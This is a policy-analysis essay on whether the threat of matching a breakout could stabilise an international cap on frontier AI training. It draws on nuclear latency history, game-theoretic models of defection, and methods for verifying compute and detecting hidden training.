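He was much more positive about it as a way to make reductions easier. The US had been doing a version of this since the 1990s. The Clinton administration cut deployed warheads but kept a large reserve in case relations with Russia went bad. The Bush administration wanted to rely less on that reserve and more on factories that could make new warheads, and the Obama administration's 2010 review adopted the same reasoning. In *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?*, a summary of his longer paper, Ford (2010) concludes that potential weapons can partly replace existing ones, probably to a greater extent than they did at the time.

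This version avoids Schelling's objection because it keeps a deployed force in addition to the factories. If Russia had rebuilt its reserve faster than the US, it would have gained some extra warheads but could not have used them to disarm the US, which would have had time to catch up.

Keeping the capacity alive was hard even with thousands of warheads still in service. The US struggled to relearn how to make plutonium pits, the cores of its bombs, and the exotic materials for an ageing warhead. Its capacity was also expensive to keep, and when the first President Bush's cuts in 1991 halved the rate of weapons production, the cost of the whole complex barely fell. Britain spread its warhead work over long, slow production runs to keep its staff busy. Russia remade its warheads continuously, so none was more than 10 or 15 years old. American weapons scientists thought this kept Russian staff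 sharper, and it probably meant Russia could produce pits much faster in a race. If so, the US and Russia had very different breakout times, even though they thought of themselves as equals.

### What latent states have experienced

In the 1990s, India and Pakistan came closer to mutual latency than any other nuclear rivals. By 1993, according to James Woolsey, then director of the CIA, both could assemble weapons very quickly, and he saw little difference between having finished weapons and being a few days from having them. In 1990 the two countries had gone through a dangerous crisis over Kashmir without going to war, as one would expect if latency deterred them, although American mediation may have been just as important.

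The arrangement ended when India tested nuclear weapons on 11 May 1998 and Pakistan followed on 28 May. India had good reason to expect that Pakistan could and would match it, but tested anyway. No cap bound either country, so this was not a defection, but it does suggest that the threat of matching does little to deter a government that wants the weapon for status or because of a third country (China, in this case). Ford makes the general point that the capacity to rearm only deters those who want nuclear weapons for an advantage that other countries' nuclear weapons would cancel. A country afraid of its neighbour's tanks might be happy to see everyone rearm. However, India and Pakistan fought a limited war at Kargil in 1999, so finished weapons did not obviously keep the peace better than latent ones had.

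Latency can also give a country influence over its allies, which is different from deterring an enemy. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice flew to Tokyo to reassure the Japanese government about the alliance, and the foreign minister, Taro Aso, then said that Japan saw no need for its own bomb. Ford thinks the United States was especially keen to reassure Japan because Japan could obviously build one.

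Countries have sometimes attacked an enemy's nuclear facilities before it had a weapon. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Israel and the US bombed Iranian enrichment plants in June 2025. Both targets had at most a latent capability, and the attackers already had nuclear weapons, so they did not have to fear a matching breakout. These strikes are stronger evidence against one-sided latency than against mutual latency.

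Counting how often other states attack or threaten latent ones would not settle whether latency deters them either. By 1997 perhaps 40 countries were technically capable of building nuclear weapons. Many were rich and some had American protection, which would make attacks rare even if latency had no effect. Some countries build enrichment plants because they have dangerous enemies, which would tend to make latency look worse at deterring attacks than it is. Most of these 40 countries also lived alongside states that already had the bomb, which is very different from a world where every state is latent and none has built a weapon.

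The treaty banning biological weapons is closer to that situation, and some defenders of virtual arsenals cite it as a hopeful precedent. Many of its members could make such weapons at short notice. But the treaty has no verification system, and the secret Soviet programme did not set off a race to match it, because Western intelligence missed it.

### What carries over to AI

The competition in speed seems likely to carry over to AI. A government that wants its rivals to believe it could match them has a reason to buy more chips, keep its best researchers together and rehearse clearing its data centres for a large training run. Each step shortens its breakout time and worries its rivals, who may find it hard to tell a rehearsal from the start of a breakout. Verification and survivability also conflict, as they do for nuclear plants, because telling inspectors where all the big data centres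 are can also reveal their locations to potential attackers.

Some parts of the problem look easier for AI than for nuclear weapons. A hidden programme is harder to run, at least for now, because a training run far above the cap would tie up a large data centre for months, whereas the last stage of a nuclear breakout may need only a few kilograms of plutonium hidden years ago. Skills should also decay more slowly, since companies would keep training permitted models every day, while weapons laboratories under a ban would have nothing to build. A cap with a strict ban on research would lose part of this advantage.

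The parties to an AI cap would also still have their nuclear arsenals. The winner of Schelling's rearmament race faces an enemy with no comparable weapons, but a country that broke an AI cap would face rivals who could destroy it, unless its superintelligence found a way to neutralise their arsenals. In this respect, an AI cap is more like nuclear reductions, where Ford thought latency useful, than like complete nuclear disarmament.

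The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is what a matched race achieves. Schell could promise that if deterrence failed, the world would return to something like the Cold War, which was frightening but familiar. A second nuclear power can deter the first with fewer bombs, as long as a few would survive an attack. Nobody knows whether a second superintelligence would similarly offset the first, or whether one that arrived four months later would make any difference. Waltz's complaint about factories is therefore stronger for AI, since even a finished superintelligence might not deter.

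A lead in AI may also grow over time if AI does most of the work of AI research. A lead in a nuclear race tends to matter less as the other side catches up, because a country with ten bombs builds its eleventh no faster for having them. Bombs also do not act on their own. If superintelligence is as hard to control as supporters of a cap fear, a second country that builds one adds to the danger from the first.

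The countries in Schell's proposal would have known how long rearmament takes, because they had built bombs before. Nobody has crossed the AI threshold, so governments would have to guess their own breakout times and their rivals'. A country that thought it was a month ahead might actually be behind.

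## Whether a matched race is a sufficient and credible penalty

Suppose that every party to a cap could reliably detect a breakout and match it. The cap would still fail if some government preferred a matched race to the cap, or if the other parties would rather let a defector go ahead than race against it. Several formal models from 2024 to 2026 address these questions. They all involve two countries and invented payoffs, so the exact numbers mean little, but they help show which assumptions matter.

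### When a government would take the gamble

Aarne and Petrie set the value of the agreement at 1 and the value of losing the race at 0. A catastrophe that ruins both sides, such as losing control of AI or a great-power war, is also worth 0. Whether a country should defect then depends on three numbers:

- U, the value of winning the race, as a multiple of the value of the agreement
- p, the probability that a race ends in catastrophe
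- q, the probability that the first country to defect wins if there is no catastrophe

A defector can expect a payoff of U × (1 − p) × q, so the cap holds if

U × (1 − p) × q < 1.

In their main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. The left side is then 1.35 × q, which stays below 1 if q is below 0.74. A government would therefore need roughly three-to-one odds of winning before it defected, and Aarne and Petrie think quick detection would make such odds very unlikely. If winning were worth 2, the limit on q would fall to 0.56, and the risk of catastrophe would have to rise to a third to bring the limit back to about 0.75.

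If the other country matches so quickly that the defector gets no head start, q is 0.5 between equal rivals, and a defector facing a 10% risk expects 0.45 × U. This is more than 1 if U is above about 2.2. A government that values winning at 2.5 times the cap would therefore defect even if it knew that its rival would start racing the same day. More latency would not help, because it can only bring q down towards 0.5.

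A value of U above 2.2 is plausible. Aarne and Petrie say that if states valued territory and resources in proportion to the amount, U would be between 2 and 10, depending on how much a state expected to have under the agreement. They chose 1.5 as a compromise between that range and the value for a state that hardly cares about gains beyond what it already holds. The table gives the risk of catastrophe above which a perfectly matched race stops being attractive.

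| Value of winning (cap = 1) | Risk above which the cap holds under perfect matching |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | Any risk, even zero |
| 2.5 | 20% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 10 | 80% |

If people overestimate the upside of winning, as *Against racing to AGI* suggests, the true value is nearer the top of this table. But a government acts on its own estimate, even if it is too high.

Aarne and Petrie's 10% risk seems reasonable for a government that has signed a cap. They start from a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. That figure includes the possibility that countries coordinate, and it probably leaves out smaller disasters, such as a war over AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also counts a war that might turn nuclear among the main dangers of racing. Governments that thought the risk was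 tiny would be unlikely to negotiate a cap.

Aarne and Petrie's report misstates the condition for the cap to hold however large the defector's head start is. It gives p > 1/U, but setting q to 1 in the report's inequality gives U × (1 − p) < 1, so the correct condition is p > 1 − 1/U. The two cutoffs are the same when U is 2, but when U is 4 the printed one is 25% and the correct one is 75%. With U at 4, someone using the printed cutoff would think a cap was safe at a 30% risk, when a defector sure of winning could expect a payoff 2.8 times as good as the cap.

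The results also depend on valuing defeat and catastrophe equally. Aarne and Petrie accept that a state would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs, and say this makes defection somewhat more tempting. That is right if defeat is less bad than they assumed. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0, perfect matching stops deterring defection once U passes 1.7 instead of 2.2. But one could equally keep defeat at 0 and value catastrophe much lower. If catastrophe is worth −3, the threshold rises to 2.9, and the cap is more stable than they thought.

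They also point out that their model is implausible when the risk is high, because it implies that no one would defect even if sure to win. In reality, a country with a huge lead could use some of it to slow down and take more care, which would lower p. Matching therefore deters in a second way, because a defector with a rival close behind has no lead to use for safety and has to accept more of the danger.

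These calculations treat defection as a single gamble. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) instead models a race in rounds. In each round, two countries choose a normal or accelerated pace, and one of them may develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which ends the game. In one version, once either country accelerates, both do so permanently, which is a simple form of matching. A normal pace is not a cap, but the incentives are similar.

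Suppose that being first is worth 10 more than being second, and that a country accelerating alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 80%, a gain of 3. If either or both accelerate, each loses 1 in expected catastrophe. In a single round, a country does better by accelerating. But each country also earns something from ordinary AI in every round without AGI, say 1 if both hold back, 0.5 if both accelerate and 1.5 if it accelerates alone. With these numbers, the threat of permanent racing keeps both countries at the normal pace as long as the chance of AGI in each round is below about 39%.

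This suggests that matching works better while the threshold is far away, since a defector close to it may well win before the punishment starts. Matching also relies on mutual restraint being more profitable in each round than mutual racing. That is doubtful for a strict cap, which would keep some useful products off the market. If both countries earned 0.5 from restraint and 1 from racing, the cap in this example would fail whatever the odds of AGI.

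### When the other country would rather wait

Aarne and Petrie assume that retaliation is certain, which fits their payoffs. A country that stays out of the race gets 0 whether its rival wins or there is a catastrophe, so it has nothing to lose by racing, however dangerous the race is.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use similar values. They assume that states care above all about their own survival, so being at an adversary's mercy is as bad as human extinction. In their example, the US is about to build a superintelligence and believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also believes there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the US holds off, so it builds. If the US had just discovered a Chinese breakout, the 20% might be closer to 100%, and it would race at almost any risk of losing control.

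Not everyone ranks the outcomes this way. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton on the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. A leader who felt the same about superintelligence would let a defector win.

Gan allows for this by letting the country that detects a breakout either restart its own programme or keep waiting. In Gan's baseline, a country gets a payoff of 1 for surviving and up to 4 more for strategic control, of which it expects half if it joins the race. A catastrophe wipes out both. Developing AI lowers its payoff by 0.8 and staying paused lowers it by 0.2. The probability of catastrophe is 10% if nobody races, 20% if one country does and 40% if both do.

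If the country waits, its expected payoff is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. If it restarts, its expected payoff is 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0, so it restarts. Gan writes the condition as a comparison between what the country regains by restarting and what it gives up. With a 60% chance of surviving, the regained control is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The country gives up 0.6 in extra development costs and 0.2 for the extra 20-point risk to its survival, or 0.8 in total. Since 1.2 is more than 0.8, the threat is credible.

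The threat also matters in this example. The cap is worth 2.5 to each country and an unanswered breakout is worth 3.2, so a country would defect if it expected no answer. A defector that is matched gets only 1.0.

Gan then replaces these risks with ones based on the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. Restarting would recover control worth only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which is less than the extra development cost of 0.6, even before counting any extra risk. The country would rather wait, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout.

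However, both countries continue safety research during the pause, which makes a race more survivable. After 6.1 months, restarting becomes the better choice and the threat becomes credible. The agreement then works only until month 10.4, because growing computing power makes a breakout faster and the necessary monitoring more expensive. The threat of matching can therefore support the agreement for a little over four months of a planned 36-month pause. Something else would have to support it for the first six months.

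If the race is safer, with a risk of 28% instead of 80%, the threat of a matched race is credible from the first day, but the cap is worth less relative to racing. So at Gan's baseline monitoring cost, the countries would almost immediately become unwilling to pay for enough monitoring.

The high-risk result depends partly on assuming that development costs are large compared with the stakes. A government that thought its independence was in danger might not care about the money. Without those costs, restarting would still be worthwhile at an 80% risk if the defector's project alone carried a risk of more than 40%. Gan's case is therefore strongest if the second country in the race adds a lot of danger.

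### How danger affects both premises

In Aarne and Petrie's model, retaliation is certain, so a higher risk of catastrophe makes the cap more stable by making the race a worse gamble for the defector. In Gan's model, the same increase can make the cap collapse, because the other country faces the same risk and may decide not to race in response.

The table compares the two calculations. In Aarne and Petrie's calculation, winning is worth 3 and matching is perfect. In Gan's, the risk from a lone defector stays at 20%, and the other values are the baseline values.

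| Risk of catastrophe if both race | Defector's payoff from a matched race (cap = 1) | Other country's gain from matching instead of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | +1.0 | The defector prefers the race |
| 40% | 0.9 | +0.4 | Matching deters |
| 60% | 0.6 | −0.2 | The other country would wait |
| 80% | 0.3 | −0.8 | The other country would wait |

With these values, mutual latency works if governments put the risk between about 33% and 53%. This range is not a forecast, because the two models use different scales, and other values would move it. If winning were worth only 1.5, there would be no lower limit. If strategic control were worth 8 in Gan's model instead of 4, the upper limit would be 72%. But a fearful government's reluctance to match seems to be a real problem.

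Similarly, a high cost of racing makes a matched race less attractive to a defector, but it also gives the other country a reason not to mobilize. According to an article in War on the Rocks, one condition for the US and China to want to warn each other about large training runs is that the cost of an emergency mobilization in response to a surprise would exceed the benefits of secrecy.

Whether the threat to match is credible depends largely on how much danger the second racer adds. In Abraham and colleagues' model it adds none, because both countries bear the full risk as soon as either one accelerates, so matching is always worthwhile in a single round. The game in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* has the same feature, since the first superintelligence defeats or prevents any later one. But its author says in the comments that if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe,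 then above some level of risk each side would prefer to pause even while the other builds. A second project probably does add some danger, because it is another chance to lose control of a system and a close race leaves both projects less time for testing.

If racing alone is dangerous enough, a cap doesn't need a threat. With Gan's baseline payoffs, an unanswered breakout becomes worse than the cap once its own risk of catastrophe passes 34%. Katzke and Futerman believe the real situation is like this, and call it a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a more pessimistic game, in which the US and China end up sabotaging each other. Adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to that game could still create conditions for cooperation. In these situations, reassuring the other side matters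 more than threatening it, and a very short breakout time could make reassurance harder.

Mutual latency works worst when a breakout looks fairly safe to the defector and a matched race looks terrible to everyone else. This could easily happen if governments disagree about the danger, since the government that breaks a cap is presumably one of the least worried and may face one of the most worried.

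Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, provide a way to see how much disagreement matters. In their model, two countries each choose to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. Pausing is more like developing slowly, because a country that pauses still has some chance of winning. For two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the outcome, their formulas give the following choices:

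| Cost of catastrophe, compared with the value of a safe win | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 times | Race | Race |
| Between 1.6 and 8.9 times | Pause | Race |
| Above 8.9 times | Pause | Pause |

A country in the middle row keeps the cap and matches a defector, which is what mutual latency requires. If both countries are in the bottom row, neither would match a defector, but neither would defect. But if one is in the top row and the other is in the bottom row, the bolder country races and the more fearful one lets it. Roussel and colleagues assume that both countries see the same cost, and leave differing beliefs for future work. They find a similar outcome, which they call Subversion, when one country is well ahead. The leader prefers to pause whatever the laggard does, so the laggard races.

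A government that persuades its legislature to support a cap by warning about extinction gives its rivals good evidence that it would not respond to a breakout by racing.

The threat doesn't have to be certain, though. With Gan's baseline payoffs, a defector sure to be caught expects to gain only if it puts the chance of a matching breakout below 32%. In Aarne and Petrie's main example, the figure is about 52%, assuming that an unanswered defector always wins unless there is a catastrophe. A government may therefore deter a breakout even if it would probably decide to wait, as long as its rivals don't know this. It is hard to say how long such a bluff would last among governments that spy on each other.

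### Restart clauses and other remedies

One remedy is to take the decision away from the government in advance. The treaty could specify that if inspectors confirm a breakout, the limits end for the other parties and their programmes restart automatically.

A clause that permits a country to match a rival's superintelligence training could save time for a government that wants to match but is slow or divided, as could the agreed grounds for nuclear rearmament that O'Hanlon wanted. It does much less for a government that would rather wait. The country still has to do the training, and leaders who think the race would probably kill everyone could leave the data centres idle. Katzke and Futerman explain that a commitment works by changing the payoffs, for example by making a broken promise embarrassing. They think no realistic commitment between states could do this when a state's survival is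 at stake.

A stronger version would build the restart clause into the chips. Aarne and Petrie describe chips whose rules expire unless the parties keep signing updates. In their designs, an expired chip shuts down or falls back to stricter rules. A restart clause would instead need the limits to lift when the signatures stop. A country could then start responding as soon as the limits expired, without waiting for anyone's permission. It would still have to start the training runs itself. But any party could end the cap by refusing to sign, and could threaten to do so to extract concessions on unrelated issues.

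If governments did manage to make the restart automatic, a false finding of cheating would do serious harm, and Gan's model leaves out false findings. With a 1% chance of one each month, the chance of at least one during a 36-month pause would be about 30%. Under Gan's baseline payoffs, a false finding would cut each country's payoff from 2.5 to 1.0. In the high-risk case, it would start a race with an 80% chance of catastrophe. A government that wanted to leave the cap might also fake evidence against its rival.

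The agreement would also have to define what triggers a restart. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that it is still unclear which conditions should determine when an agreement relaxes its limits. A restart clause is even harder to get right, because it has to be triggered early in a real breakout but not by a company's slightly oversized training run.

A limited response may be more credible than a full race. If a defector trains a model ten times larger than the cap allows, the other country could train a comparable one, stop there and offer to restore the cap. This would be cheaper and less dangerous than heading for superintelligence, so a cautious government might do it. But the government would need good information about what the defector had built, and the response would probably be useless against a defector about to cross the threshold.

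Safety research is another remedy, and it makes the threat credible in Gan's high-risk case. But it also makes defection more attractive, because a lower risk of catastrophe raises the defector's expected payoff in Aarne and Petrie's inequality. Gan suggests requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research, verified along with the pause. In the simulation, this reduces the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan assumes that this benefit disappears if either country defects, which gives both another reason to stay. In practice, a defector would keep what it had already learned.

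Other penalties don't require a second race. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving each bloc the power to disable much of the other's AI hardware by withholding operating licences. Switching off a defector's chips would do the other country little harm and add no new danger, so the threat seems much more credible than matching. The threat fails if the defector has learned to bypass the licences, which a country planning a breakout would certainly try to do. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that a threat of physical sabotage isn't believable because neither the US nor China has the means to carry it out short of nuclear weapons.

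A final difficulty is that, under Gan's baseline payoffs, both countries would be better off returning to the cap (2.5) than finishing the race (1.0) once a defector is caught. If the defector offers to stop, the other country has a strong reason to accept. But a government that expects forgiveness has little to lose by trying to cheat, because it gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 2.5 if it doesn't. Gan's model avoids this by ruling out renegotiation. An automatic clause that did the same would restore the penalty, but it would also stop the countries from ending a race that neither wants.

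A compromise is to let the defector return on worse terms. Aarne and Petrie suggest that it could temporarily accept more transparency and more intrusive inspections. The terms need to be harsher if the defector is less likely to be caught in time. With Gan's baseline payoffs and a 50% chance of being caught in time, the terms would have to lower the defector's payoff from returning to the cap by 0.7, more than a quarter of what the cap is worth. With a 90% chance, a reduction of about 0.08 would be enough.

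## Detecting a defection while there is time to answer it

Every penalty in these models, whether a matched race or harsher terms for a returning defector, depends on someone detecting the breakout before the defector benefits from it. Gan works out how much monitoring that would take and whether the two countries would be willing to pay for it.

### How much monitoring deterrence needs

Gan's main example has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop advancing their AI, and then the follower secretly starts again. It needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, because about four fifths of its early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and there is less to pick up as the gap closes. The response window is the time after a secret defection begins in which a response can still deny the defector its gain. Here it is those 12 months minus the time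 the leader needs to restart, which Gan sets to zero.

The intensity of monitoring, m, is the average number of findings it would produce per month while a secret programme is running. The chance that monitors catch the programme within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so doubling the window raises that chance exactly as much as doubling the intensity.

With Gan's baseline payoffs, a government that breaks out is gambling between 3.2 if nobody answers and 1.0 if its rival matches it, instead of the 2.5 it gets from the cap. Compared with a matched race, escaping detection gains the defector 2.2 and keeping the cap gains it 1.5. It therefore has no reason to defect if its chance of escaping is at most 1.5 / 2.2, or about 68%. Gan expresses this as a breakout temptation, ln(2.2 / 1.5) = 0.383. The least monitoring that deters is then

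m = temptation / window = 0.383 / 12 ≈ 0.032 findings a month.

This is a low bar. At that rate, monitors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme, and would have a 32% chance of finding it within the 12-month window. That is enough to remove the expected gain from defecting, because a 32% chance of a payoff of 1.0 and a 68% chance of 3.2 average out to 2.5, the same as the payoff from keeping the cap.

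But deterrence in this sense only removes the incentive. A government that tries anyway, perhaps because it values winning more than Gan supposes or thinks it is unusually good at hiding, has a 68% chance of success, which would not reassure a rival that considers losing ruinous. To cut that chance to 10%, the countries would need 0.19 findings a month, six times as many. In Gan's example, one finding a month costs each country 27, so 0.19 would cost each 5.2, but the cap is worth only 1.5 more to each than a race. That gain would justify at most 1.5 / 27, or 0.056, findings a month, so with these numbers the countries could expect to catch at most 49% of breakouts.

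### Why the window shrinks

During the pause neither country's AI improves, but both keep adding compute. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Since quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, each country's potential research speed doubles every year. A follower that defects late starts with the same AI as one that defects early but has more chips, so it catches up faster.

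| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Cost to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 |

Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring, the amount it gains by avoiding a race, so the agreement can no longer be supported from some point between months 18 and 24. Gan puts that point at month 18.9, when the window has fallen to 6.9 months. Enough monitoring could still deter a breakout after that, but neither country would think it worth paying for.

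A treaty's standard for detection can go out of date even if nobody breaks the treaty. Suppose inspectors have to find any violation within a year, which would be about right on the first day of the pause. If the follower defected 12 months into the pause, it would catch up with the leader 8.6 months later. Inspectors who found the violation ten months after it began would have met the standard but been too late.

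All of these inputs are illustrative. Gan had no evidence to guide the choice of payoffs, and took the follower's lag, its catch-up time and the speed of progress from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The cost of monitoring and the growth of compute affect the date most. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until at least month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, the countries would never sign. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the date would fall to month 10.9. Halving the speed of AI progress hardly changes the date, but Gan kept the follower's catch-up time at 12 months in that test, so there was little reason to expect a difference.

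Compute may grow more slowly than Gan assumes. Gan's assumption that it doubles every six months implies fourfold growth a year, whereas *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's stock of compute grows around 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI also expects each further tenfold increase to take about a year longer to build. At that pace the window would still shrink, but more slowly.

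Gan's window closes when the follower passes the frozen leader, but the follower may not go on to win. In the simulation, a leader that ignored the breakout and restarted on schedule after 36 months would still reach the top of the capability scale first, in month 39.6, because the follower advances slowly once it has nobody to learn from. The window therefore matters mainly if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it to attack. However, the window is shorter if the two countries start out closer in capability.

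### Breakouts in known data centres

How quickly real inspectors could find a breakout depends mostly on where the training happens. They could probably find it very quickly in a data centre they already know about. In tests reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), a power meter outside the chips usually revealed, within a day, training hidden among ordinary work, and hiding the training from the meter took a lot of extra compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also proposes using security cameras and checking building designs for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

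Chips could report where they are and what they are doing. Scher and colleagues would use the security features of modern chips for this, but only to supplement other checks, because the method has limits. A country might tamper with chips during manufacture so that they report falsely. To catch this, Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of finished devices. Testing one chip in 1,000 would give a 63% chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 altered chips. By the same formula, the chance is more than 99.9% for a batch of 10,000. Tampering on the scale of a breakout would therefore be hard to hide, if the tests can recognise an altered chip.

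A delay of a day is far shorter than a window of 12 months or the 31 months that Gan's rule allows, which suggests that defection is easy to deter inside known data centres. A careful defector would presumably use chips that the inspectors don't know about instead.

### Hidden chips

Public records let Epoch AI trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) say they think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, based only on public information. A treaty requiring owners to declare their chips would presumably lower it.

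The size of an AI data center is usually measured in H100s, Nvidia chips that each do about 10^15 operations a second. Satellite images reliably reveal sites with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s or more, mainly because of their cooling equipment. The smaller a site is below that size, the more it looks like an ordinary building. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis by outside researchers, and that intelligence agencies may do better. It also applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

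Electricity use is another clue. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, though analysts would probably need the electricity company's help to detect that load. No single method finds everything. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) reached that conclusion about underwater data centers, an unlikely kind of site, in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*

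Whether a hidden site matters depends on what it could do before anyone found it. In the hypothetical case with a cap at 10^24 operations and a threshold at 10^27, a single training run on chips working at full speed would take these times:

| Hidden chips (H100s) | Time to reach the cap | Time to reach the threshold | Could it stay hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.2 years | Quite possibly, with active concealment |
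| 100,000 | 3 hours | 116 days | Difficult, but not impossible |
| 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 12 days | Roughly the most that could be missing |

Real training runs are slower than this, because chips rarely work at full speed. Even so, a site of 10,000 chips could break the cap in a few days, though it would need years to reach the threshold. To reach it within 12 months, the defector would need about 32,000 chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a hidden site of that size.

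Mutual latency can therefore work even if inspectors miss some hidden chips, but they must either keep hidden sites so small that a breakout would take years or force the defector into large sites that they can find. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track new chips from the factory, because so few firms can make them, and could halt production if tracking failed. A secret programme would then have only the chips its government hid before signing.

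This seems to weaken Gan's argument that the window for answering a defection shrinks over time. Gan assumes that the secret programme's research capacity grows at the same rate as everyone else's. If all the new chips go into declared data centres, a defector can use them only by training where inspectors have meters and cameras. The window would still shrink if a country broke out openly, but the other country would know at once. Gan's argument would apply in full if chip tracking failed, or if a government could switch its declared data centres to forbidden work and keep the inspectors out for long enough.

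### Training spread over many small sites

A defector could also divide a training run among many small groups of chips and connect them over the internet. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later noticed that smaller groups could escape this rule. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes also registering any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s. In MIRI's simulations, a secret run would then cost nearly twice as much and need five times as many sites.

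The institute thinks it highly unlikely that such a network could stay secret. It would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and any technician might report it in return for protection. American or Chinese inspectors could also demand to see a suspicious site at short notice, and evidence from one site might lead them to the others.

This argument seems right for a company or a criminal group. It is less convincing for a government that can vet its technicians and punish those who talk. Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, but they did not learn how large it was until one of its scientists defected in 1989. The argument also leaves out timing. A network with tens of thousands of sites will probably leak eventually, but a leak after two years is too late if the window is 12 months. Apart from the power meter,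 hardly any of the proposed methods come with an estimate of how long detection would take.

### Better algorithms

Chip counts and power meters reveal almost nothing about better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of these innovations. Eight H100s is half the size of the smallest cluster that the draft treaty would register, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

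In the hypothetical case, a secret improvement that made training ten times as efficient would lower the threshold from 10^27 operations to 10^26. The hidden site with 10,000 chips would need 116 days instead of 3.2 years, and inspectors would have seen nothing change. A country could do this research for years without breaking the limit on compute, then start a training run that its rivals thought was impossible.

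In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues suggest revising the compute limit whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. This would help with advances that somebody publishes or uses in a declared model, but not with those a government keeps for its own breakout.

Some things make secret research easier to catch. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail at larger scale, so researchers eventually need big clusters to test them. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code of training runs on declared clusters for unfamiliar methods, which would stop a defector from using its secret advances there. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, so inspectors could interview many of them.

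Scher's catalogue lists 28 methods, of which whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work look most useful against covert projects. A US programme for reporting financial crime has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, and Scher would copy its rewards and anonymity. A less encouraging precedent is the treaty banning chemical weapons, which lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, with no right of refusal, but no member has ever demanded one.

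Scher guesses that criminalising the research would cut effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its former level. That would slow progress worldwide, but it might not slow a state project much, because the state decides whom to prosecute.

### Ambiguous evidence and false alarms

Evidence of a defection would often be ambiguous, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how a government could misread it in either direction. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. They might also miss a new model architecture. The release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 surprised senior American policymakers, and its developers gave much of the credit for the model to better algorithms.

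False alarms could easily outnumber true ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a rival attempts a breakout, and that monitors would catch 32% of attempts, as in Gan's example. Suppose they also have a 1% chance each month of raising a false alarm. The yearly chance of a true alarm is then 1.6% and that of a false one is about 11%, so around seven alarms in eight would be false. Even if monitors caught 90% of breakouts, most alarms would still be false unless the false alarm rate also fell. If it fell to a tenth of its original level, about four alarms in five would be true.

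Gan's example can be extended to include an 11% chance that a false alarm starts a race whatever the two countries do. This affects an honest country and a cheat equally, so it doesn't change how much monitoring is needed to deter a breakout. But it lowers each country's gain from the cap over racing from 1.5 to 1.33, so each will pay less for monitoring. The agreement then ends when the window reaches 7.8 months instead of 6.9, which happens around month 15 instead of month 18.9.

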